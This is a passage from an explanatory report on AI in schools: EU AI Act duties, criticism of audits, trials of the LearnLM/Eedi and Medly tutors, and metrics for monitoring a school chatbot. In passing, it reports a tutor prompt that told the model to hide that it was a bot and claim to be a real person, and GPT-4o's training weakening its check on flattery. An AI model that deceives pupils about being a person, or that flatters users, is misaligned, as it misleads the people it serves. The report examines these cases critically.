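Under Article 26, a school that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If the school has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must tell them both and suspend its use of the system. The provider investigates and corrects the fault. The provider also uses data from schools in its monitoring under Article 72, so it can notice a fault that appears only once or twice in any one school.

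A *serious incident* includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The night-time delay at the invented school would not count, because the pupil came to no harm. A log limited to what the law requires would therefore leave out such near misses.

The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for some appeals. A European university that deleted its logs after that period could lose the evidence before a case as slow as the Australian nursing student's ended. But if the automatic logs contain pupils' conversations, a European school might not be allowed to delete the text after 30 days, the period suggested earlier for the invented school. It would have to reconcile the duty to keep logs with data protection law.

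A school can take on the provider's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, an institution that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A teacher could make the school a provider by writing a system prompt that has an ordinary chatbot grade coursework.

### When the duties apply

The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Under the new *Article 113*, the first three sections of Chapter III apply to high-risk uses in education from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. These sections include Article 26, so its duties don't yet apply to schools and universities.

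The duties to monitor education products and report serious incidents, set out in Articles 72 and 73, probably also begin in practice in December 2027, although a regulator or court could disagree. Both articles formally took effect on 2 August 2026, because they are in Chapter IX and the delay covers only Chapter III, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes. But they concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

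Preparations are also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission has not finished the guidance on serious incidents that it issued in draft in September 2025. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the postponed rules begin. Several countries have not yet appointed the authorities that would receive the reports.

The amendments also weakened the rule on user training. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This duty covers ordinary uses as well as high-risk ones, so it is still broader than anything in England's product standards. But a school could reasonably claim to have complied after a single training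 session.

The amended Act makes fairness comparisons easier but does not require them. A new Article 4a lets any provider or deployer process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a similar permission. The article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

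### Criticism of regulation by audit

Some critics think governments rely too much on audits. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued in 2023 that audits can strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. Because there is no agreed definition of harm, a company or its paid auditor can choose the tests that threaten it least. The company can then show lawmakers a good report, and they may feel less need to ban anything. The institute also objected that auditors usually examine technical performance and ignore the business model and the setting in which people use the product.

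Part of this criticism applies to England's standards. A supplier that chooses its own measures of child development can choose flattering ones, and "sufficient" testing is a vague requirement. Some of England's other standards are more specific. For example, a chatbot must not give a full solution before the pupil has tried anything, and a teacher can check this in five minutes. The AI Now Institute itself contrasts broad audits with regulators' inspections, which test whether a company has broken a clearly defined rule.

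It also accepts that some audits have mattered, particularly those by journalists and researchers with no contract with the company. The Associated Press's analysis of Gaggle and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens support that view. The Associated Press depended on the district's records, which is a reason to require institutions to keep records and let outsiders inspect them. The UK government also wants more independent checks, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to support a high-quality market in them. But auditors in such a market may depend on income from the companies they assess, so a larger market would not by itself make them independent.

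Audits can also favour large firms because much of the cost does not grow with sales. In an invented example, if an assessment costs £50,000, a supplier with 2,000 schools pays £25 per school and one with 50 schools pays £1,000. The amended AI Act lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to €150 million use simpler technical documentation and a quality management system suited to their size. White & Case point out that many of the underlying requirements still apply to them. A government certifier could also help by publishing its test questions and marking scheme, so that small suppliers need not develop their own.

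The hardest criticism to answer is that an audit starts from the assumption that the product will be used. The AI Now Institute quotes Gansky and McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. The students suing the Lawrence district could accept that every alert was accurate and still object to the search. An audit can provide evidence about benefits and harms, but somebody accountable to the public has to decide whether to use the product.

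Outright bans such as New York's moratorium address this objection directly, but they need checking too. A district that removes chatbots from its devices still has to check whether teachers have kept using them through personal accounts and whether pupils have moved to products with no safeguards.

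## Measuring safety and learning in the same trial: AI tutors in UK schools

Suppliers of classroom AI rarely offer good evidence that pupils learn from it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* that a pilot backed by the Department for Education found many firms making claims about their products' impact, most of them "impossible to substantiate". Two randomised trials in UK schools provide better evidence. In one, Google and the maths platform Eedi checked an AI tutor's messages for harm and tested what pupils learned. The other, of a science tutor called Medly, measured learning, with a separate analysis for disadvantaged pupils, but did not check safety.

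### A tutor behind every message

Eedi gives pupils short units of multiple-choice maths questions. Each question has three wrong answers, and Eedi has matched each of them to a common misconception. A pupil who gets the first question in a unit wrong receives help and then tries the same question again.

The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared three kinds of help in a seven-week trial in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint after a mistake and the other 74 to have an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced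 it before it reached the pupil.

All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. They worked in both kinds of chat. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same either way.

LearnLM's system prompt instructed it to ask short questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistake, and not to give the answer. Like GPT Tutor in Turkey, LearnLM had teachers' notes to work from, because the prompt included the pupil's wrong answer and Eedi's explanation of the likely misconception.

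### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unedited. The share is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. After the trial, another Google model did a first sort of the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, and researchers and tutors reviewed them. They found no harmful content and five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another had a Chinese word in an English sentence. The other three misstated details, such as which answer the pupil had chosen.

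The LearnLM team reports this as an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. But nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, so the figure relies on tutors having caught every mistake. If they caught half, LearnLM made about ten errors, of which five reached pupils. If they caught a quarter, it made about 20, of which 15 reached pupils. The finding of no harmful content has the same limitation.

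Tutors may have missed problems in the messages they approved. In a simulation after the trial, they handled an average of 3.5 supervised chats at once, and a person who has just approved ten good messages may read the eleventh less carefully. An auditor could have someone who did not supervise the chats read a random sample of the approved messages (the next section covers what such a sample can show about rare harms). The auditor could also slip some wrong drafts into practice sessions, with adults playing the pupils, and count how many the tutors approve.

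The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Tutors made about a third of their changes, in roughly 310 drafts, to improve factual or contextual clarity, but the reviewers classed only five drafts as factually wrong. In one case, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question could easily have confused a 13-year-old, but it was not factually wrong.

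### What pupils could do next

The researchers measured learning at three points: when pupils retried the question they had missed, by the end of that unit, and on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic. Pupils answered this first question before receiving any help with it. The percentages are adjusted for pupils' earlier performance.

| Help after a mistake | Correct on retry | Any later question in the unit correct | First question on next topic correct |
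|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after LearnLM with a tutor than after a tutor alone. The 95% *credible interval* is −1.4 to 12.4 points, meaning that, under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. Under the same model, the probability that the supervised AI was better is 93.6%. This is encouraging, but it is still plausible that there was no difference. Eedi's press release overstated the result by saying that the research "reveals" that AI with human supervision "outperforms" human-only support. In *Launched* (2026), Eedi more reasonably calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

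The next-topic result also leaves out pupils who did not start the next unit that day. It includes 70% of the chats with LearnLM and 75% of those with human tutors. Chance could explain that gap, but if weaker pupils were more likely to stop after a chat with LearnLM, the comparison would overstate LearnLM's performance.

The comparison with hints has a different weakness. The researchers counted a chat as a hint if the pupil cancelled it before the first message. Pupils who turn down help may be less motivated, in which case counting their cancelled chats as hints would make hints look worse than they are. The 10-point gap between LearnLM and hints is large enough that tutoring probably still has some benefit.

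All these questions came the same day, often within minutes. The design could not have measured a lasting effect of LearnLM anyway, because the same pupils switched between the two kinds of chat.

### Whose result is it?

No pupil in the trial used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the 66.2% measures the combined performance of the model, its prompt, Eedi's notes and the tutors. Tutors changed a quarter of all drafts, and a typical chat had about eight messages, so if the changes had fallen at random, about 91% of chats would have contained at least one. The real share is probably lower, because tutors likely made several changes in difficult chats and none in easy ones.

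Pace accounted for 44.3% of the changes. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the pupil had the right answer, so tutors stepped in to let the pupil move on. One tutor said that students "got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted tone, for example by greeting a pupil whom the tutor had helped before. Without these changes, more pupils might have given up, and reviewers checking for harmful content would not have counted this as a problem.

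Some of the tutors' edits point to faults that Eedi could fix in the prompt. The prompt told LearnLM to use "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors then had to delete. It also allowed LearnLM to "dig deeper" when a pupil already knew the answer. A log of edits can therefore serve as an incident log, because a change that tutors make every day should be made in the prompt instead.

The prompt also relied on the tutors when it told LearnLM to hide that it was a bot and gave it a reply for rude pupils that included "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" That claim was more or less true while a tutor approved each message, but it would be false if Eedi removed the tutor. Under England's newer product standards, chatbots should not suggest that they are people.

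Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up teaching ideas from LearnLM's drafts while supervising it. If they used those ideas when tutoring alone, the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of chat.

Supervisors account for nearly all of the cost, so there will be pressure to remove them. In the simulation, LearnLM let a tutor complete about 41 chats an hour instead of 35, which cut the estimated cost of a chat from £1.00 to 86p. The AI cost less than half a penny per chat. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that ministers want to trial AI tutoring that could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. Having a teacher read every message would be expensive at that scale.

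An experiment by Ennion and McLellan at an English sixth-form college gives some idea of how an AI tutor does without supervision. Downes (2026) describes it in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*. Students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, with a one-to-one human tutor, an AI tutor or ordinary internet search. According to a Xinhua report carried by East Money (2026), which gives results for 149 students, those with a human tutor solved the most problems. Afterwards, 5.8% of them felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search group. However, the AI group reported trying harder in the second round than the human-tutored group. The experiment can't show how much supervision adds. The AI tutor was a different product from LearnLM, and because students had help throughout, the number of problems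 they solved does not measure what they learned.

To find that out, Eedi would have to vary the supervision. It could randomly assign chats to full review, review only when a filter flags a message, or a check of a random sample afterwards. Researchers would then compare pupils' learning and the errors that reached them under each arrangement. Testing first with adults playing the pupils would show whether the lighter checks were safe enough to try in a classroom.

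### Medly and GCSE science

Medly is an AI tutor that sets exam questions for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. It marks written answers against the exam board's criteria and adjusts the difficulty. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly with pupils in Years 9 and 10 who were revising topics they had already studied. Medly paid for the evaluation, and a separate organisation, WhatWorked Education, carried it out.

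Teachers ran 39 small trials in biology, chemistry or physics. After a first test, software randomly assigned each pupil to one of two groups. For four weeks, one group did a weekly Medly activity of about 30 minutes. The other spent 30 minutes a week revising the same topic with anything except Medly, and some used other revision websites. The trial therefore measures the benefit of Medly over ordinary revision, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

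Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. After adjustment for the first test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the other group averaged 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks (95% interval 1.39 to 3.73) is 0.33 standard deviations. The estimates were 0.31 in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the trial found no evidence that the effect really differed between subjects.

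The trial's main weakness is that it lost 285 pupils: 27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the comparison group. If Medly kept some pupils in the trial who would otherwise have left, and all of them were top scorers, removing them would shrink the remaining Medly group by about 8% and cut the effect to roughly 0.18 standard deviations, assuming marks follow a bell curve. The uneven losses alone therefore probably don't explain the result, though a more complicated pattern of losses could still distort it.

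AI marked the tests, but each class's own teacher checked the marks and could change them. A teacher who knew which pupils had used Medly, and hoped that it worked, might have marked those pupils slightly generously. Harrison and colleagues recommend independent marking in future. They don't describe how teachers supervised the second test, so it is unclear whether it would have met the 19-university trial's rule on AI-proof exams.

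### Disadvantage and engagement

Harrison and colleagues compared pupils eligible for free school meals, a proxy for the extra funding called the Pupil Premium, with other pupils. The estimated effect was 0.28 standard deviations for disadvantaged pupils (−0.04 to 0.59) and 0.35 for the others (0.18 to 0.52). They found no clear evidence that the effect differed between the two groups.

This does not show that both groups gained equally. The interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, while the average benefit was only 2.56 marks, so one group could have gained far more from Medly than the other. Comparing effects between groups takes many more pupils than estimating one overall effect, especially when one group is small.

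Pupils who answered more questions on Medly also scored higher, by 0.18 marks per extra question. At that rate, 14 extra questions correspond to about as many marks as the whole effect measured in the trial. But pupils chose how many questions to answer. Keen pupils probably answered more and also revised more in other ways, and some pupils may have had better access to a computer. If a head teacher set everybody a target of 14 more questions, marks might rise by much less. To measure the effect of extra practice, researchers could encourage or assign randomly chosen pupils to do more.

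Teachers returned a survey about how they had used Medly for only six of the 39 trials. Four had used it in lessons and two for homework, and only four had attended a training session. Several had trouble logging in, especially on phones. With so few replies, the evaluation cannot show how much the result depended on teachers' training or on when pupils used the product.

### Repeating short trials as the product changes

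Harrison and colleagues argue for many small trials because products change faster than researchers can evaluate them. By the time researchers publish the results of a large trial, the company may have replaced the model, the feedback and the safeguards. In each small trial, a teacher tests the current version for a few weeks, using shared software for random assignment and analysis. Other teachers repeat the test with later versions, and researchers combine the results, recording which version each trial used.

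Even a four-week trial is long for a deployed system, because the system can change before the trial ends. The invented school with the homework chatbot makes 26 changes a year, so about two would fall within a four-week trial on average. The school could postpone changes to its own prompt and policy until the trial ended, except for urgent safety fixes. The vendor replaces the model only three times a year, so most trials would finish without a new one.

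A single teacher's trial is far too small to be informative. On average, 16 or 17 pupils completed each Medly trial, about eight in each group. For a trial with n pupils per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the effect must be at least about 3.96/√n standard deviations.

| Trials combined | Pupils per group | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher's trial | 8 | 1.4 |
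| All 39 Medly trials | 322 | 0.22 |
| Four rounds of that size | 1,288 | 0.11 |

The last row assumes that the effect stays the same in every round. If the vendor has changed the product between rounds, the combined figure is an average over versions, including some that no longer exist. Analysing each version separately avoids this, but each analysis can then detect only larger effects. A reasonable compromise is to combine rounds when only the product's appearance has changed and to separate them when the vendor has changed how the tutor gives hints or marks answers.

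Repeating trials also gives a vendor more chances of a lucky result. If a product has no effect, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of ten trials will show a statistically significant gain. Schools should therefore look for a public list of all the vendor's trials, each registered before it started, and not rely only on the results on the vendor's website.

A four-week trial with a test at the end cannot show whether gains later grow or fade. Eedi says that in a two-year trial of its own platform, pupils finished 0.30 standard deviations ahead, with effects that built over time. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds school trials, is recruiting for three studies in 2027. One compares guided and standard modes of the same AI tools, much as the Turkish trial compared two prompts, and includes a group that revises without AI. It tests pupils without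 AI one or two weeks after the revision session.

Large conventional trials are still needed because an average across a wide range of schools is more useful for a national decision than a result from a few enthusiastic teachers. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) studied an adaptive maths tutor with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools, using a standardised test. The EEF reports that pupils assigned to the tutor made one additional month's progress on average. They used it for 32 minutes a week, although the programme encouraged 45 to 60.

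### Which outcomes each trial covers

Researchers have since registered two larger trials of AI tutoring on Eedi. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) extends the first trial. Brazão, of Eedi, plans to keep 1,200 pupils on one kind of help for a whole term, with tutors still supervising the AI. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), a separate Harvard study, involves about 15,000 pupils in 28 schools during 2026–27. Its AI tutor starts a chat after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The public description does not mention anyone approving the AI's messages.

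| Trial | Safety | Fairness | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and Eedi | Review of edited and rewritten drafts | Not reported | Questions answered the same day |
| Medly | Not measured | Effect by disadvantage, with wide intervals | Test after four weeks |
| Brazão's Eedi trial | No outcome listed | No outcome listed | Standardised test after a term |
| Goel's Eedi trial | No outcome listed | Effect on low-income pupils, a main outcome | Standardised test after a year |

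Only the smallest of these trials has a safety result, and a teacher approved every message in it, so we can't assume the result applies when pupils get the AI's messages directly. The trial also didn't compare groups of pupils, although its prompt treated them differently. When Eedi predicted a score below 50%, the prompt included a warning that the pupil would "really struggle" and an instruction for LearnLM to use brief, simple language. Pupils with a predicted score of 80% or more got help with more advanced ideas. This might suit both groups, or it might hold back pupils whom Eedi underestimates.

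Such gaps are common. In an earlier 2026 review, Stanford's AI Hub for Education found that causal studies had largely left out AI's effects on educational equity and on students' social and emotional development.

A short trial could include the missing measures without much extra work. The 332 pupils in the Medly group who took both tests had up to 1,328 weekly activities between them. Reviewers could have read a random sample of these for wrong marking, harmful replies and signs of distress that nobody followed up. They could also have checked whether these problems were more common for disadvantaged pupils, although a sample from one round would reveal only large differences.

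## Combining safety, fairness and learning into one set of metrics

Even if a trial measured safety, fairness and learning together, a school would have to decide what to do when the results conflict. For example, a prompt that allows fuller explanations might raise test scores but also let through more harmful replies. There is little agreed guidance on this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. It found no settled answer on what thresholds to set, how often to check or how to measure benefits to people.

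Suppose a school district runs one homework chatbot for 24,000 pupils, who have about 200,000 conversations with it a month, or 10,000 each school day. All the district's figures and limits in this section are invented.

### What to count, and how often

| Metric | Formula | Denominator | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate, by severity | 1 − unsafe conversations / conversations read | Randomly sampled conversations | Daily, over the last 20 school days |
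| Timely response | Alerts read within 30 minutes / all serious alerts | Serious alerts | Daily |
| Gap in wrongful blocks | False positive rate for one group − rate for the other | Harmless messages from each group | Monthly |
| Learning gain | (Average mark with chatbot − average without) / standard deviation | Pupils who took a test without AI | Termly |
| Gap in learning gains | Gain for one group − gain for the other | The same pupils, by group | Termly |

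The district uses two levels of severity. A *moderate* case could upset or mislead a child, such as a reply with extreme dieting tips. A *serious* case could contribute to injury, abuse or death, such as a reply that ignores a mention of suicide.

The choice of denominator affects the result. If pupils start splitting their homework into twice as many short conversations, the share of unsafe conversations may halve even though pupils see as many harmful replies as before. The district also counts the pupils affected, because 100 unsafe conversations could involve 100 pupils or only five.

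Response times come from the timestamps in the incident log. An ordinary program should check these times, because language models are poor at checking rules about the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that models' accuracy fell as the events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. When a model labeled each event and a logic program checked the sequence, even small models matched or beat the best models working alone.

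### No unsafe conversation in 3,000

In one month, reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, 150 each school day, and find none unsafe. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.1%. Up to 200 of the month's 200,000 conversations could therefore have been unsafe.

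One day's sample of 150 conversations can rule out only rates above 2%, so the district recalculates the rate every day from the last 20 school days. Even a month's sample is far too small for the worst harms. Reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations, more than pupils have in a month, to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. The district therefore acts on every serious case it confirms instead of setting an acceptable rate, and it looks for weaknesses by sending invented messages from test accounts.

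The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every unsafe conversation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the district's reviewers notice only half of the unsafe conversations, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 400 conversations a month.

At two minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 100 hours to read. A language model could judge them more cheaply, but the district would have to correct for its mistakes. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula:

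true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The correction reverses the earlier calculation of how a detector distorts the rate of cognitive offloading. Suppose the AI judge flags 3% of conversations as unsafe. It detects 90% of the unsafe ones, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 500 conversations that people had marked as harmless, or 2%. The corrected rate of unsafe conversations is (3 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 1.1%.

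That figure is imprecise because the false positive rate was estimated from only 500 conversations. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%, and the corrected rate from zero to about 2.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for including this uncertainty in the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that both the estimate and its interval can be unstable when people have checked few of the judge's decisions.

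For rare harms, the district would do better to use the judge as a filter. The judge could screen 20,000 conversations, and people would then read the 600 or so it flagged. This takes 20 hours instead of 100 and covers more conversations. But people would not see any harms the judge missed, so they should also read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

### When more reports are a good sign

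Incident reports are a poor source for the safety rate, because they depend on people's willingness to report. Suppose staff file ten reports in September and 25 in October, after a training day on how to recognise problems. If the rate in the random sample has not changed, the most likely explanation is that staff now report more of what they see. A district that treated the rise as a failure would discourage them from reporting. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe already complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

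Drug regulators face the same problem when doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is. The district can follow this advice by calculating its safety rate only from the random sample and setting no limit on the number of reports.

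Auditors still have to investigate each serious report, because a random sample will usually miss something that happens twice a year. A sudden rise in reports of one kind also deserves attention, even if training explains most of it.

### Who gets wrongly blocked

In one month's sample, the filter blocked 400 of the 40,000 harmless messages (1.0%) sent by pupils fluent in English, and 160 of the 10,000 (1.6%) sent by pupils still learning it. Staff need to read only the blocked messages to get these figures. They can count the rest as harmless because real dangers are too rare to noticeably change the totals.

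The gap is 0.6 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

0.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.010 × 0.990/40,000 + 0.016 × 0.984/10,000)

or roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points. This treats all the messages as independent, but one pupil may send 20 messages about the same blocked topic. If m is the number of messages per pupil and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same pupil, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 messages per pupil and a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to between about 0.15 and 1.05 points. The filter still seems to treat the groups differently, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

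The gap doesn't show whether the filter reacts to how pupils write or to what they write about. For instance, pupils learning English might more often ask the chatbot to translate words on the blocklist. To find out, an auditor can send the filter pairs of messages that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators on thousands of prompts that a language model had rewritten in five dialects of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English.

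OpenAI's moderation service had a different fault. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in standard English, but it missed more of the harmful ones when they were in African American or Jamaican English. Comparing only wrongful blocks would not reveal this, so a district should also compare how often the filter catches real dangers in each group's writing.

Matched wording can also make an apparent gap disappear. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on hate-speech examples, including sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. In the full set, the models seemed to flag harmless statements about some groups too often. Most of that difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the set included for only some groups, and it largely vanished in the matched sentences. Even with matched wording, two of the models missed hateful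 statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The study compared groups mentioned in messages, but the method also works for comparing groups of writers.

Even if a paired test finds no gap in the district's filter, pupils learning English are still losing help with their homework. In that case, the remedy would be an exception for translation requests rather than a new filter. Paired tests also have a weakness, because a language model imitating a learner or a dialect may not write as real pupils do.

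### Small groups and conflicting definitions of fairness

Confidence intervals are very wide for small groups. If 40 deaf pupils send 300 harmless messages in a month and the filter blocks six, the rate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 3.6%. Nine months of similar data would narrow the interval to between 1.5% and 2.5%, but by then the filter will have changed several times. Testing the filter with paired messages gives results sooner, but doesn't show how these pupils experience it.

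The district can't decide which kind of fairness it wants by collecting a larger sample. The best-known dispute over kinds of fairness concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS was fair by another standard, because a given score was equally reliable for both groups.

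*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, imperfect predictions of it cannot have both equal error rates and equal reliability across the two groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) derives similar conflicts for risk scores.

For example, suppose the district's alert software detects 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, whoever writes them. Suppose also that dangerous messages are four times as common among pupils learning English as among other pupils, perhaps because some of them have fled a war.

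| Per 10,000 messages | Fluent in English | Learning English |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 10 | 40 |
| True alerts | 9 | 36 |
| False alerts | About 100 | About 100 |
| Precision | 8% | 27% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert about a fluent pupil is much less likely to be correct. To give both groups a precision of 27%, the software would have to flag harmless messages from fluent pupils a quarter as often. Pupils learning English would then face four times as many wrongful alerts per harmless message.

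The district has to choose one definition before it sees the results. For wrongful blocks and alerts, it could reasonably choose equal false positive rates, because these errors harm pupils who have done nothing wrong. It should also publish precision, since people who prefer the other definition have a legitimate complaint that calculation can't resolve.

### How many pupils a learning result needs

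To measure learning, the district turns on the chatbot for a random selection of pupils' accounts, then compares the marks of pupils with and without it on a test taken without AI. By the formula used earlier for the Medly trials, the district needs 1,570 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations.

Pupils in the same class may share their chatbot accounts, so the district might prefer to assign whole classes. With 25 pupils in each class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' marks, the number of pupils needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, to about 5,340 pupils, or 214 classes, in each group. Adjusting for pupils' marks on an earlier test can reduce this number considerably.

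A fairness indicator for learning needs even more pupils. If a fifth of the pupils are learning English, detecting a 0.1 difference between their gain and everyone else's requires about 9,800 pupils in each group, even with individual assignment. That is four-fifths of the district's pupils. The district will have to combine several terms or share data with its neighbours, and until then it should report the gap as unknown.

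Figures from the chatbot's logs can't replace these tests, just as better responses to alerts in the Kenyan clinics did not show that patients were healthier.

### Why a single score can reward harm

The simplest way to combine the metrics is a *weighted index*, which turns each result into a score and takes a weighted average. Suppose for now that the district is choosing between two configurations and knows their true rates. Safety gets half the weight, and fairness and learning get a quarter each. The safety score is the percentage of conversations that are safe. The fairness score is 100 minus 20 for each percentage point of the gap, and the learning score is 100 for a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (SD).

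| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations | 0.05% (100 a month) | 0.50% (1,000 a month) |
| Gap in wrongful blocks | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Learning gain | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Safety score | 99.95 | 99.50 |
| Fairness score | 94 | 92 |
| Learning score | 25 | 50 |
| **Index** | **79.7** | **85.3** |

Configuration B ranks above A, although it produces ten times as many unsafe conversations and has a wider fairness gap. Safety has the largest weight but hardly affects the ranking, because every plausible safety score is close to 100. If fairness and learning split the remaining weight equally, safety would need more than 96% of the total weight for A to rank higher.

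The district could stretch the safety scale so that a rate of 0.5% unsafe conversations scores zero. A would then win easily, but the ranking would depend on a choice of scale that few readers of the index would notice. A gain in learning could also still offset harm, since on the new scale an extra 0.016 standard deviations would make up for 20 more unsafe conversations a month.

An index always produces an answer, and it forces people to state their priorities. But Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, note that a good one usually takes long research and broad agreement within an organisation, and that staff can find the results hard to interpret. Combining signals can also weaken an important one, as in OpenAI's training of GPT-4o, where a new signal based on users' ratings helped weaken the signal that had been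 limiting flattery.

### A dashboard or a set of floors

A *dashboard* displays the results side by side without combining them. A dashboard for configuration B would show the 1,000 unsafe conversations. But without a rule for acting on the figures, people can decide afterwards which ones matter. The staff who chose B might point to its test scores while the safeguarding lead points to the harm, and the outcome may depend on who is more senior. OpenAI had both favourable numbers for GPT-4o and doubts from its testers, and it released the model anyway.

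The district could instead set *floors*, meaning minimum levels on some metrics that no gain on another can offset. For errors and gaps, a floor takes the form of a maximum. The district would choose the configuration with the largest learning gain among those that satisfy

unsafe conversations ≤ 0.3% and gap in wrongful blocks ≤ 0.5 points

Configuration B fails on safety, so its higher test scores don't count. The district can still try to find out which part of B helped pupils learn and add it to A.

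*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) develops this idea for AI systems in general. An institution turns each of its values into a measurable limit, and a breach of any limit triggers a response, such as more human review or a return to the previous version. Basir recommends the smallest intervention that brings the system back within all its limits. The paper's sample scorecard covers fairness, autonomy, clarity of explanations and mental effort, but not learning, and its status column is blank. Basir also suggests adding penalties for social harm to the ordinary training objective, which makes it a weighted sum with the same weakness as an index.

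Vadlamani and colleagues add uncertainty. They describe auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty", so the auditor estimates the risk that a system is breaking a limit instead of comparing one number with another. Under this approach, the district's gap of 0.6 points doesn't prove a breach of the 0.5-point limit, because the interval includes values on both sides. A floor therefore needs three possible results:

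- **Met:** the whole interval is on the acceptable side.
- **Breached:** the whole interval is on the wrong side.
- **Unclear:** the interval includes the limit, so the district needs more data.

Both works are proposals. Basir illustrates the method with hypothetical examples and leaves trials in real institutions to future work, while Vadlamani and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Neither work includes a test of whether institutions that adopt floors harm fewer people than those that use an index or a dashboard.

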